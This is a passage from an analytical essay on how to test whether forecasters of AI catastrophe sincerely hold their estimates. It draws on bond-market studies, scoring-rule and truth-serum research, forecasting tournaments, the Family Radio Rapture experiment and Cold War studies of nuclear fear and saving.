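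To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the analysis. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, random dates gave a result as extreme about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time for 30 days on either side. Yields fell significantly in both windows for the 17 releases around which forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer. They showed no significant change for the other 13, around which forecasters moved the date back. Dropping any single date, including one four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, leaves the results similar, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes them lose significance.

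The meaning of the fall is much less clear. In a simple model in which all investors share the same prospects, the average release lowered either investors' expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start in 2022 with an estimate of at least 26% per decade and then, on average, lower it as AI improved. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi regard the model's assumptions as implausible.

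To test whether changing fears of extinction could be the whole explanation, they also compare an ordinary government bond with an inflation-protected one that pays on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. For bonds of nine years or longer, the ratio did change, so something else, perhaps expected inflation, must also have moved prices.

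Other economists have proposed explanations that involve no change in expectations of catastrophe. Maresca's second model is one. Ricardo Caballero suggests that gains from AI go to wealthy households, which save much of the money and so push rates down. Howard Kung and colleagues argue that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer, although the cost of insuring against an American default barely moved around the releases. Daniel Björkegren, however, finds that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

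When Andrews and Farboodi reported that yields fell around releases in 2023 and 2024, Marginal Revolution answered the question in their title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, with "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude from the same pattern that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to AI. Their conclusion is reasonable if "transformative" includes both good and bad outcomes, but we can't infer from the study how likely investors think catastrophe is.

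Share prices are at least as hard to interpret. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which was written mostly by AI agents, presents a model in which a sudden AI advance raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it. The household ends up 25% poorer, while AI stocks gain. Households therefore buy those stocks as insurance, and even a 1% chance of such an advance roughly doubles the stocks' price-to-dividend ratio compared with other stocks. A higher chance of extinction shrinks this effect because investors would not be alive to collect the gains. A high AI stock price could therefore reflect optimism about the company's profits or fear that AI will make most households poorer.

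### Accuracy and sincerity

Suppose an expert says there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, and real interest rates stay low. The expert should take the low rates seriously as a sign that many well-informed people disagree, even though the incentive to correct bond prices is weak. But the rates can't show whether the expert believes the estimate, because one person's savings are far too small to move them.

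To test an expert's sincerity, an observer has to know how the expert responds to the price. Chow and colleagues pointed out that anyone who thinks investors are wrong can borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates. An expert with money to invest has a reason to make that bet if they predict that investors will panic within a few years, but not if they expect catastrophe to come without warning. As with the puts, the observer therefore has to ask whether the expert expects a market crash before the catastrophe.

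AI companies show how far prices and sincere belief can diverge. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026) describes a podcast that covered, among other topics, why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates. The five technology firms that spent $380 billion in 2025 were on course to spend about twice as much in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter warn that they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The bond market gives some reason to think these firms are too optimistic, but it would be absurd to conclude from it that they are only pretending to expect a boom.

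## Rewarding honest forecasts of events that cannot be settled

Bets and investments reveal a person's beliefs only if an observer knows a good deal about their other plans and expectations. Paying for the forecast itself seems more direct. Forecasting tournaments do this with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the highest expected reward for reporting their true credence. These rules work for questions about next month's weather but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast or collect the reward. Researchers have therefore designed substitutes that pay forecasters before anyone knows the outcome.

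### Why honesty earns the best score

The quadratic rule, or Brier score, penalizes a forecaster by the square of their error. Someone who reports a probability *q* loses (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If their credence is *p*, they expect to lose

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), and the other term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Its expected value is also highest when *q* equals *p*. For a forecaster whose credence is 30%, the two rules give the following results.

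| Report | Expected quadratic penalty | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |

A scoring rule can seem fair and still reward dishonest forecasts. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, this forecaster, who believes the probability is 0.3, would expect a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4*q* for reporting *q*, and would do best by reporting zero.

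The quadratic rule gives forecasters very little reason to be careful about small probabilities. If an organizer pays $100 minus $100 times the penalty, someone who believes the 0.38% median of the Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters but reports the AI experts' 3% earns, on average, only about 7 cents less than by reporting 0.38%. The logarithmic rule separates small probabilities more sharply, but it is awkward to use for payments because a forecaster who almost rules out an event that then happens can lose an unlimited amount.

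### Paying in chances of a prize

The proof that honest reporting is best assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment. Under the $100 version of the quadratic rule, someone who honestly reports 5% gets $9.75 if the event happens and $99.75 if it doesn't. A cautious person would report a higher probability, giving up a little of the likely payment to get more in the unlikely case. If they believe the probability is 5% and value each payment at its square root, their best report is about 10.5%, so an observer who takes the report at face value will overestimate their probability by a factor of about two.

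Hossain and Okui proposed a remedy in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). The forecaster can win a single fixed prize, and the report changes only the chance of winning it. If the reported probability is *q*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. Since there are no intermediate payouts for a cautious person to prefer, anyone who wants the prize should maximize the chance of getting it.

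For someone who believes an event is 80% likely, the rule offers these chances:

| Report | Chance of winning if it happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honesty is still the best policy here, but shading the report by ten points costs only one point in the overall chance of winning.

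### What people did when they saw the incentives

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether the binarized rule makes people honest in practice. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and students at the University of Pittsburgh reported the chance that it was red. The experimenters had told them that chance, for example eight in ten, so students only had to repeat it to be honest. The experimenters told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning $8.

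One group of about 60 students could also see exactly how each possible report would change their chances of winning, while another group of 60 could not. Reports were false 41.5% of the time in the first group and 21.7% of the time in the second. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Most of the extra false reports lay between the true chance and 50%. Several students explained afterwards that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

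A calculator that worked out students' overall chance of winning reduced false reports only to 32.5%. Another group started without the figures and learned them gradually from feedback, and their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same pairs of lottery chances without asking for any belief, and most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance. So the students had mostly understood the question, and the reward led them to give false reports.

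This bias would matter a lot for a rare disaster. Someone who thinks an event is 1% likely but reports 11% raises their chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the event happens, and lowers it from 99.99% to 98.8% if it doesn't. A person who prefers those odds will report a probability eleven times their actual estimate.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa's *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull toward the middle by reanalyzing the original laboratory data, without running a new experiment. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule with simply asking people, and with a method in which a randomly drawn number decides whether the respondent bets on the event or plays a lottery with known odds. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than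 simply asking. The random-number method also reduced accuracy, though by less, and both took people more time and effort. Being good with probabilities helped people under the random-number method but not under the binarized rule, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary by CRC TRR 190, the research center that published the paper. An earlier online comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021), found no difference in average accuracy between the two reward schemes and a flat fee.

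Participants in these experiments mostly had to report a number they had been given, so a reward could do little good and some harm. Rewards have done better when the forecast takes research, so these results don't show that rewards are always useless.

### When only survivors collect

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction by 2040 a 30% chance, and an organizer will pay them in 2040 by the $100 quadratic rule. If humanity survives, an honest report earns $91 and a report of zero earns $100. If it doesn't, no payment is of any use. The honest report is therefore worth 0.7 × $91, or $63.70, and the report of zero is worth $70. In general the forecaster maximizes

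(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*²)

which is highest at *q* = 0 for any credence short of certainty. The logarithmic and binarized rules fail in the same way. This is state-dependent utility at its most extreme, and it also occurs in ordinary business. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who wants to know whether the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy once the quarter is over. The respondent should say there is no risk, because they will get paid only if there turns out to have been no bankruptcy.

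Uncertain payments can still reward honesty. If an organizer scores one forecast in ten, chosen by lot, the expected value of every possible payment falls by the same proportion, so honesty remains the best strategy. Extinction, by contrast, cancels only the payments for one answer. Even without that difficulty, few people would work harder on a forecast for a reward due in 2100, so the organizer needs something to score the forecast against now.

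### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts. The organizer recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into separate teams, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully and reach a sound answer can best predict that answer by studying the question too.

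Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can do so without careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modeling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modeling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, the other two have to do it too.

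Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information the other team lacks, such as an important article in an obscure language. Large teams that share what they find reduce this problem. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Friends on opposite teams could still agree on their answers in advance. Lehmann describes an experiment with a simpler scheme that paid online workers for matching reports. The workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while workers on a fixed fee were more truthful.

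Reciprocal scoring did well in its main test. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned people to three groups competing for $100 prizes. The first group's prizes rewarded accuracy, the second's rewarded coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third's were awarded at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the third by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. They also spent a few minutes longer on the survey. On a second measure, which covered each person's full range of uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against the outcome.

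The method was more likely to work in this test than it would be in a survey on AI. As Lehmann points out, ordinary participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, whose judgment they had reason to trust over their own. AI specialists have no such reason to defer to another group of AI specialists, let alone to forecasters they think have misunderstood the problem. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but the study could show only that the teams agreed, because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments didn't adopt.

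A worse defect for checking sincerity is that reciprocal scoring rewards people for hiding unusual estimates, which are the ones critics most want to check. A researcher who believes 30% but expects the other group's median to be 3% earns the most by reporting 3%. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. If this researcher cares about it as much as about the prize, they will report 16.5%, halfway between their own estimate and the median they expect.

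### Reciprocal scoring in the tournament

In the Persuasion Tournament, participants gave their own forecasts on questions that nobody could settle in time and separately predicted what others would say. The organizers could score those predictions without waiting for the outcome. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of work and discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants could also earn rewards for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

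Because the questions are separate, participants have no incentive to move their own estimates toward the crowd's. But the prize doesn't reward them for reporting those estimates honestly either, so the tournament's extinction estimates still depend on good faith, much as they would in an ordinary survey.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who were better at predicting other people's views tended to give lower estimates of the risk. One possible reason is that people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at judging risk. But if people assume that others think as they do, those with typical views will predict others well without any special insight. Most participants gave low estimates, so this alone could produce the pattern.

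### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a method that tries to reward unpopular opinions as readily as popular ones. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn a bonus:

bonus for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

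The average here is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards the predictions for accuracy, using the logarithmic rule.

The method works because people can treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose an organizer asks AI researchers whether they personally put the chance of catastrophe this century above 10%. Before considering their own answers, they all think it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the field would honestly say yes. A yes is three times as likely if the higher figure is correct, so a researcher whose own answer is yes gives that figure a 75% chance of being correct and predicts that half the others will say yes. A researcher whose own answer is no gives the higher figure a one-in-three chance and predicts that a third of the others will say yes.

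If 60% say yes, the average prediction for yes will be about 42.5%, so each researcher who says yes earns a bonus of ln(0.60/0.425), or 0.34. The table gives the other bonuses and what each kind of researcher expects to earn, assuming everyone else is honest.

| Answer given | Bonus if 60% say yes | Bonus if 20% say yes | Expected by someone who believes yes | Expected by someone who believes no |
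|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

The person who believes yes and the person who believes no both do best by telling the truth, even though the first might easily be in the minority and the second expects to be in the majority. The organizer can pay them the same day, so a later extinction wouldn't prevent payment.

The example depends on everyone starting from the same view of the field, but Lehmann notes that starting views often differ widely in practice. A worried researcher might already be sure that most colleagues secretly agree. They would then learn nothing new about the field from their own opinion, and the bonus would give them no particular reason to be honest. The method also needs a large group, and respondents who coordinate on a false answer can earn as much as honest ones.

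Most tests of the method didn't explain the formula to participants but just told them that honest answers would earn the most, a practice Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". It works rather well. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people giving away real earnings donated 44%, while people answering hypothetically said they would donate 77%. Others who answered hypothetically but were told that honesty would pay said 47%. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a donation when it was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The assurance lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%.

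These results are mainly evidence that telling people honesty pays makes them more truthful. Danz and colleagues' students, for example, were more truthful when they had heard only that honesty paid. The results are weak evidence for the formula itself, although in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments people became more accurate from seeing their scores alone. But under Prelec's method, honesty is guaranteed to pay only if everyone else is honest and the method's assumptions hold. The assurance may therefore be false, and AI researchers are more likely than most people to look up the formula.

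### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays out without ever learning what happened. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability. The last forecast then stands in for the truth, and the organizer pays earlier forecasters according to how much closer to it they moved the market. If a forecaster changes the market's probability from *q*₀ to *q* and the last forecast is *r*, they receive

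*r* × ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

A forecaster who raises the estimated probability of a catastrophe from 5% to 10% gains 0.036 if the final forecast is 12% and loses 0.024 if it is 4%.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's contribution, so their answer should reflect more information than any earlier one. An early forecaster might try to mislead them, but a single false report matters less as more independent information arrives in between. Forecasters too near the end receive a flat fee instead of being scored against the last answer, because they could have influenced it too much. The design also discourages everyone from repeating the same number, because nobody would then improve on the forecast before theirs and the scored forecasters would earn nothing.

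Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning it is each forecaster's best choice as long as the others are honest too. They left experiments to future work, and the proof needs assumptions that fit the AI debate badly. It requires forecasters to start from a common view and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Such forecasters would come to agree as they shared what they knew. In the Persuasion Tournament, however, superforecasters and experts argued for months and few changed their minds, even though they could earn money for persuading each other. The proof also requires each person's evidence to be independent of the others', given the truth, but people who worry about AI have often read the same essays.

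If forecasters start from different views, a market that scores them against the final forecast instead of the truth still gives them an incentive to agree with the crowd, because it rewards them for guessing who will forecast last. A pessimist who expects the last forecaster to be a skeptic, for example, should report a low probability of catastrophe.

### Scoring forecasts of nearer events

Organizers can avoid relying on other people's opinions by scoring forecasts on questions that will soon have an answer, then checking whether accurate forecasters hold different views about the long run. The tournament included many such questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

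Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
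| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' higher estimate of extinction may not be the better one, because experts in other fields also expected fast change, and that made their forecasts less accurate. Climate experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. That formula had an advantage, since many of the questions concerned unlikely events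 that didn't happen or trends that move slowly.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. This is a setback for using short-range accuracy to decide whose estimate of extinction to trust. But 38 questions on subjects as different as bioweapons and carbon capture may be too crude a test, and skill at forecasting AI in particular could still matter. More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

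Another approach is to choose near-term questions that bear on the danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people, some of whom gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance while others gave it 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. For example, a worried participant might give some milestone a 40% chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 35% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of the milestone, these average out to the 20% estimate. An organizer can use an ordinary scoring rule to reward an honest forecast of the milestone, but the 35% and the 10% remain unrewarded, so an exaggerator could inflate both without losing any reward.

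A near-term forecast can still reveal one kind of inconsistency. Suppose someone gives extinction from AI by 2036 a 50% chance, and says it can't happen unless AI systems are doing most AI research by 2033. To be consistent, they must give that milestone at least a 50% chance. If they give it only 20% when paid for accuracy, they have contradicted themselves. Risk aversion is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because it tends to push reported probabilities toward 50%. A high forecast for the milestone would be only weak evidence that someone expects disaster, as would a bet on explosive growth.

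## How closely behavior follows belief when people expect disaster

Few people who forecast AI catastrophe have made a large bet or entered a scored tournament, so critics mostly judge them by how they live. Living an ordinary life is evidence that a forecaster is insincere only if people who expect a disaster usually live differently from other people. Psychologists have measured how well attitudes predict actions in general, and economists have studied people who expected nuclear war or the Last Judgment.

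### Attitudes, intentions and actions

Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies that compared people's attitudes with what they later did. The average correlation was 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half of a group favors doing something and half of the group does it, a correlation of 0.38 means that 69% of those in favor do it, compared with 31% of the rest.

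In *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), Wallace, Paulson and colleagues drew on 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behavior for actions of average difficulty under average social pressure. The correlation fell to 0.30 for harder actions that other people pressed participants to perform. A forecaster with a family and an employer faces this kind of pressure to keep paying into a pension, whatever they think about AI.

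Attitudes also predict behavior poorly when the two concern different actions or different targets. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, found strong relations only when both the action and the target matched. Armitage and Christian give the example of using people's attitude to religion to predict whether they will go to church. Someone who thinks well of religion may still dislike sermons. A researcher who wants to know whether people will exercise at the gym next week should ask how they feel about exercising at the gym next week.

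An estimate of AI catastrophe isn't about any particular action, so it should predict pension payments poorly even among people who are completely sincere. That excuse doesn't work for Bloom's professor, though, because getting from "99% within ten years" to a view about retirement saving takes very little reasoning.

Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, found a higher average correlation between attitudes and behavior, 0.52 across 128 groups of participants. Most were students in laboratories who had just formed an opinion about something unfamiliar, such as a set of puzzles or a proposed university exam, and who acted on it within two weeks. These conditions strongly favor a close match between opinion and behavior, but the correlation was still only 0.37 when people gave their opinion in public and acted in private, or the reverse, compared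 with 0.54 when both were public or both were private. It was also lower for people who had received information on both sides of the question (0.43) than for those who had received only one side (0.55). AI forecasters often state their estimates in public and manage their money in private, and most have read many arguments on both sides.

People also fail to do things they intend to do. Prestwich (2015) describes a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. Typically, 47% of the people who intended to act didn't, while only 7% of those who had no such intention acted anyway. If half of a group intends to act, these figures imply that 88% of the people who act intended to, as did 34% of those who don't. Action is therefore much stronger evidence that someone intended to act than inaction is that they didn't. Even when experiments changed people's intentions by a medium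 to large amount, behavior changed by only about a third of a standard deviation, according to *The Intention-Behavior Gap*.

Someone with an automatic pension payment will keep saving unless they act to stop it. A worried forecaster who has meant for a year to cut the payment therefore saves just as much as if they had never worried. But inertia explains only decisions that people can put off. It doesn't explain why someone would take on a new 30-year commitment, since that requires them to act.

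### The Family Radio experiment

In 2011 economists tested a much more definite belief. Harold Camping, the president of the American Christian network Family Radio, taught that the Rapture would come on May 21 that year. God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until God destroyed it on October 21. Either way, Camping's followers would have no use for money after May 21.

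For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on two Sundays shortly before the date. They paid people $5 in cash to take part, then offered them a choice between another $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks. Participants saw a sheet with amounts up to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 at once. The experimenters flipped coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew one of the amounts from a bag. Participants who had circled that amount got a check for it, dated four weeks ahead, and the others got a $5 check dated that day. Participants did best by circling honestly, because the circles affected only whether they received the amount drawn, not how large it was.

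For comparison, the team made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they believe nobody can know the date.

The two groups' answers barely overlapped. Of the 23 Camping followers whose answers the team analyzed, 22 preferred $5 immediately to any larger sum offered later, including $500. The other follower would wait for $200 or more. The 29 Adventists required a median of $7 to wait, and an average of about $20.

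The Adventists' answers make it possible to turn the followers' refusals into a credence. If $7 in four weeks is worth the same as $5 now, waiting by itself reduces the value of a dollar to about 71 cents. For a follower who is equally impatient and gives the world a probability *p* of carrying on as usual, the offer of $500 is worth

0.71 × *p* × $500

This is less than $5 only if *p* is below 1.4%, so the follower's credence in the Rapture must be at least 98.6%. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 96.5% for the follower who would wait for $200.

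The team also varied how much a refusal cost by giving some participants' choices a 50% chance of counting and others' a 6% chance. Someone who secretly expected life to go on but refused every offer would have given up about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second. Followers refused just as firmly in both. University ethics rules kept the team from offering more than $500, so nobody knows whether a few thousand dollars would have led any followers to choose differently.

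The sample was small, and about half of the people the team approached declined after reading the consent form. Some objected that the exercise was too much like gambling or working on the Sabbath. Those objectors were probably among the strictest believers, so their absence is unlikely to have made the group look more devout than it was. Distrust is a more serious worry, because a follower who doubted that the later check would be good would also have taken the $5. But the Adventists, dealing with the same strangers, mostly accepted a later check worth a few dollars more.

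Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) concluded from the result that such groups "really mean it", at least in an experiment. Cowen, who helps run that blog, asks people who warn about AI for similar evidence, a choice with money at stake that fits what they say.

The followers were sincere but wrong. Within hours of the predicted time, members of an online forum were proposing new dates, usually no more than a day away, and on May 23 Camping announced that a "spiritual" judgment had taken place. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that the followers had in a sense chosen their belief, because their doctrine promised salvation only to those who believed fully. The experiment doesn't prove this, but it shows that a belief with little evidence behind it can still control what people do with money. Evidence that AI pessimists gain friends or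 status from their pessimism is therefore not enough to show that they don't believe it.

### The same offer to an AI forecaster

Most AI forecasters are more like the Adventists than Camping's followers. On average, the Adventists put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetimes at about 40%, yet they handled money normally. Their behavior was consistent with their belief. If they had 40 years left to live and thought the danger was constant, the chance in any four weeks was about 0.1%, and an extra half a cent would have offset that risk on a $5 payment.

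The table applies the same reasoning to the estimates discussed earlier. It assumes the danger stays constant and leaves out ordinary impatience, so it shows only the extra money that fear of catastrophe should lead someone to demand.

| Belief | Chance within four weeks | Sum in four weeks worth $5 now | Sum in five years worth $100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% within 40 years (Adventists) | 0.1% | $5.00 | $107 |
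| 50% within 10 years | 0.5% | $5.03 | $141 |
| 99% within 10 years (Bloom's professor) | 3.5% | $5.18 | $1,000 |
| 98.6% by a date within the four weeks (Camping's followers) | 98.6% | $357 | $7,100 |

Even the professor's forecast would justify asking for only 18 cents extra to wait four weeks. The median Adventist wanted $2 extra for the same wait, probably for reasons that had little to do with the end of the world, and some wanted much more. An experiment could not detect an 18-cent effect among answers that vary so widely. The Family Radio test worked because Camping had named a day, and few AI forecasters make such specific predictions.

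A longer delay would make the professor's belief easy to detect. If he chose $100 today over $900 in five years, while colleagues with the same salary would wait five years for $200, it would be hard to doubt him. The test would be less clear for someone who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years, because people differ in patience and in how far they trust a stranger to pay. It would also measure only belief in extinction, since a forecaster who expects a takeover with survivors might still want the money badly.

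The team also promised not to publish individual answers and tried to keep participants from talking to each other, so a follower had no audience to impress. AI forecasters, by contrast, have themselves announced most of the financial choices they are known for, such as Colbourn's bet, which he made partly to show how serious he was. Kraus found that attitudes and behavior agree more closely when people report their own behavior, which is a reason to be careful with what forecasters tell interviewers about their savings.

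A comparison group would be the easiest part to reproduce, because AI researchers who give low estimates often have the same jobs, pay and age as those who give high ones. Without that group, a worried researcher's low savings could reflect either fear or poor money management.

### Living with the threat of nuclear war

During the Cold War, much of the public gave high probabilities to a disaster with no predicted date. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of how people in the United States responded to the threat of nuclear war. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Fiske calculates that people were in effect giving themselves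 about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

Fiske sums up their response as "Most people do nothing." Most didn't write to their representatives, give money to campaigns or sign petitions, and they seldom worried. This is good evidence that people who give a high estimate often live ordinary lives. It doesn't show that the estimates were insincere, since nobody had much reason to lie to a telephone interviewer about the chance of war. But many respondents may not have had a firm figure in mind until the interviewer asked.

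The main differences between antinuclear activists and people who did not act were that the activists thought about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and believed that citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that nobody could prevent a war but that they could live through one. Both groups thought their actions would help. Fiske also describes preliminary evidence of a "hedonist" type, who gave war a high probability and thought this risk justified enjoying life now. Caplan expects that reaction from sincere pessimists, but it was only one of several. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war quite possible and beyond anyone's power to prevent, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime.

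In November 1983, the television film *The Day After* showed the aftermath of a nuclear attack. For a few weeks, people thought about nuclear war much more, and some called antinuclear groups for information. Their estimate of the chance of war didn't change, so they called because they were thinking about the danger more.

This helps to explain the behavior of AI researchers who had barely thought about the question before giving a number in a survey. It is a weaker explanation for people who work on AI risk every day and believe that their work can reduce it. We should expect them, like Fiske's activists, to do something about the danger. Whether they should also spend their savings is a separate question. A one-in-three chance of death over 40 years is about 1% a year, which in the saving model raises yearly spending from 3% of wealth to about 3.5%. That change is too small to notice in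 one person's spending, though an economist might find it in the savings of a whole country.

### Nuclear fear and national saving

The economist Joel Slemrod looked for that effect in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982). He compared American private saving from 1948 to 1979 with the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* think the world is to nuclear war. Americans saved an average of about 10% of their income over those years. After allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, Slemrod estimated that the saving rate was 1.7 percentage points lower when the clock stood at two minutes to midnight than when it stood at twelve minutes to midnight.

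Slemrod used a simple model of saving to check whether people could plausibly react that strongly. In the model, a ten-point rise in the chance of a fatal war within about 30 years lowers the saving rate of someone with γ = 2 by about two points. The estimated reaction is therefore a reasonable size, but the evidence for it is thin. The clock moved only eight times in 32 years, and it reflects the opinion of a few editors. Many other things that affect saving also changed between the 1950s and the 1970s, and Slemrod did not regard the tests as conclusive.

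Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used a better measure of fear: surveys in which Gallup's affiliates asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years from 0 to 10. Slemrod compared 20 rich countries by the share of people who put the chance at 50% or more. The saving rate was 4.1 points lower where that share was ten percentage points higher, after allowing for economic growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men worked. The 1990 version covers 19 countries and has the same estimate.

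That figure is too large to take at face value. The 20 countries saved about 15% of their income on average. If ten people in every hundred become frightened and the rest save as much as before, national saving can fall by 4.1 points only if each frightened person saves 41 points less. That would mean going from saving 15% of their income to spending 26% more than they earn. People below the 50% line in those countries may also have been more afraid and saved less, but it is more likely that part of the difference is unrelated to war.

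The estimate also depends on Slemrod's method. Without the other explanations for saving, the effect was 2.5 points. When each country counted equally, instead of large countries counting for more, the estimate fell to 2.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out the United States, where fear was high and saving low, made little difference. Slemrod also points out that "world war" may not mean the same thing in every language. Most Americans took it to mean nuclear war, but people elsewhere may not have.

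Data on individuals avoid some of these problems, because people in the same country share a government and a pension system. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, analyzed telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, and more likely to plan to cut their saving. The relation held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many economic, demographic and psychological differences.

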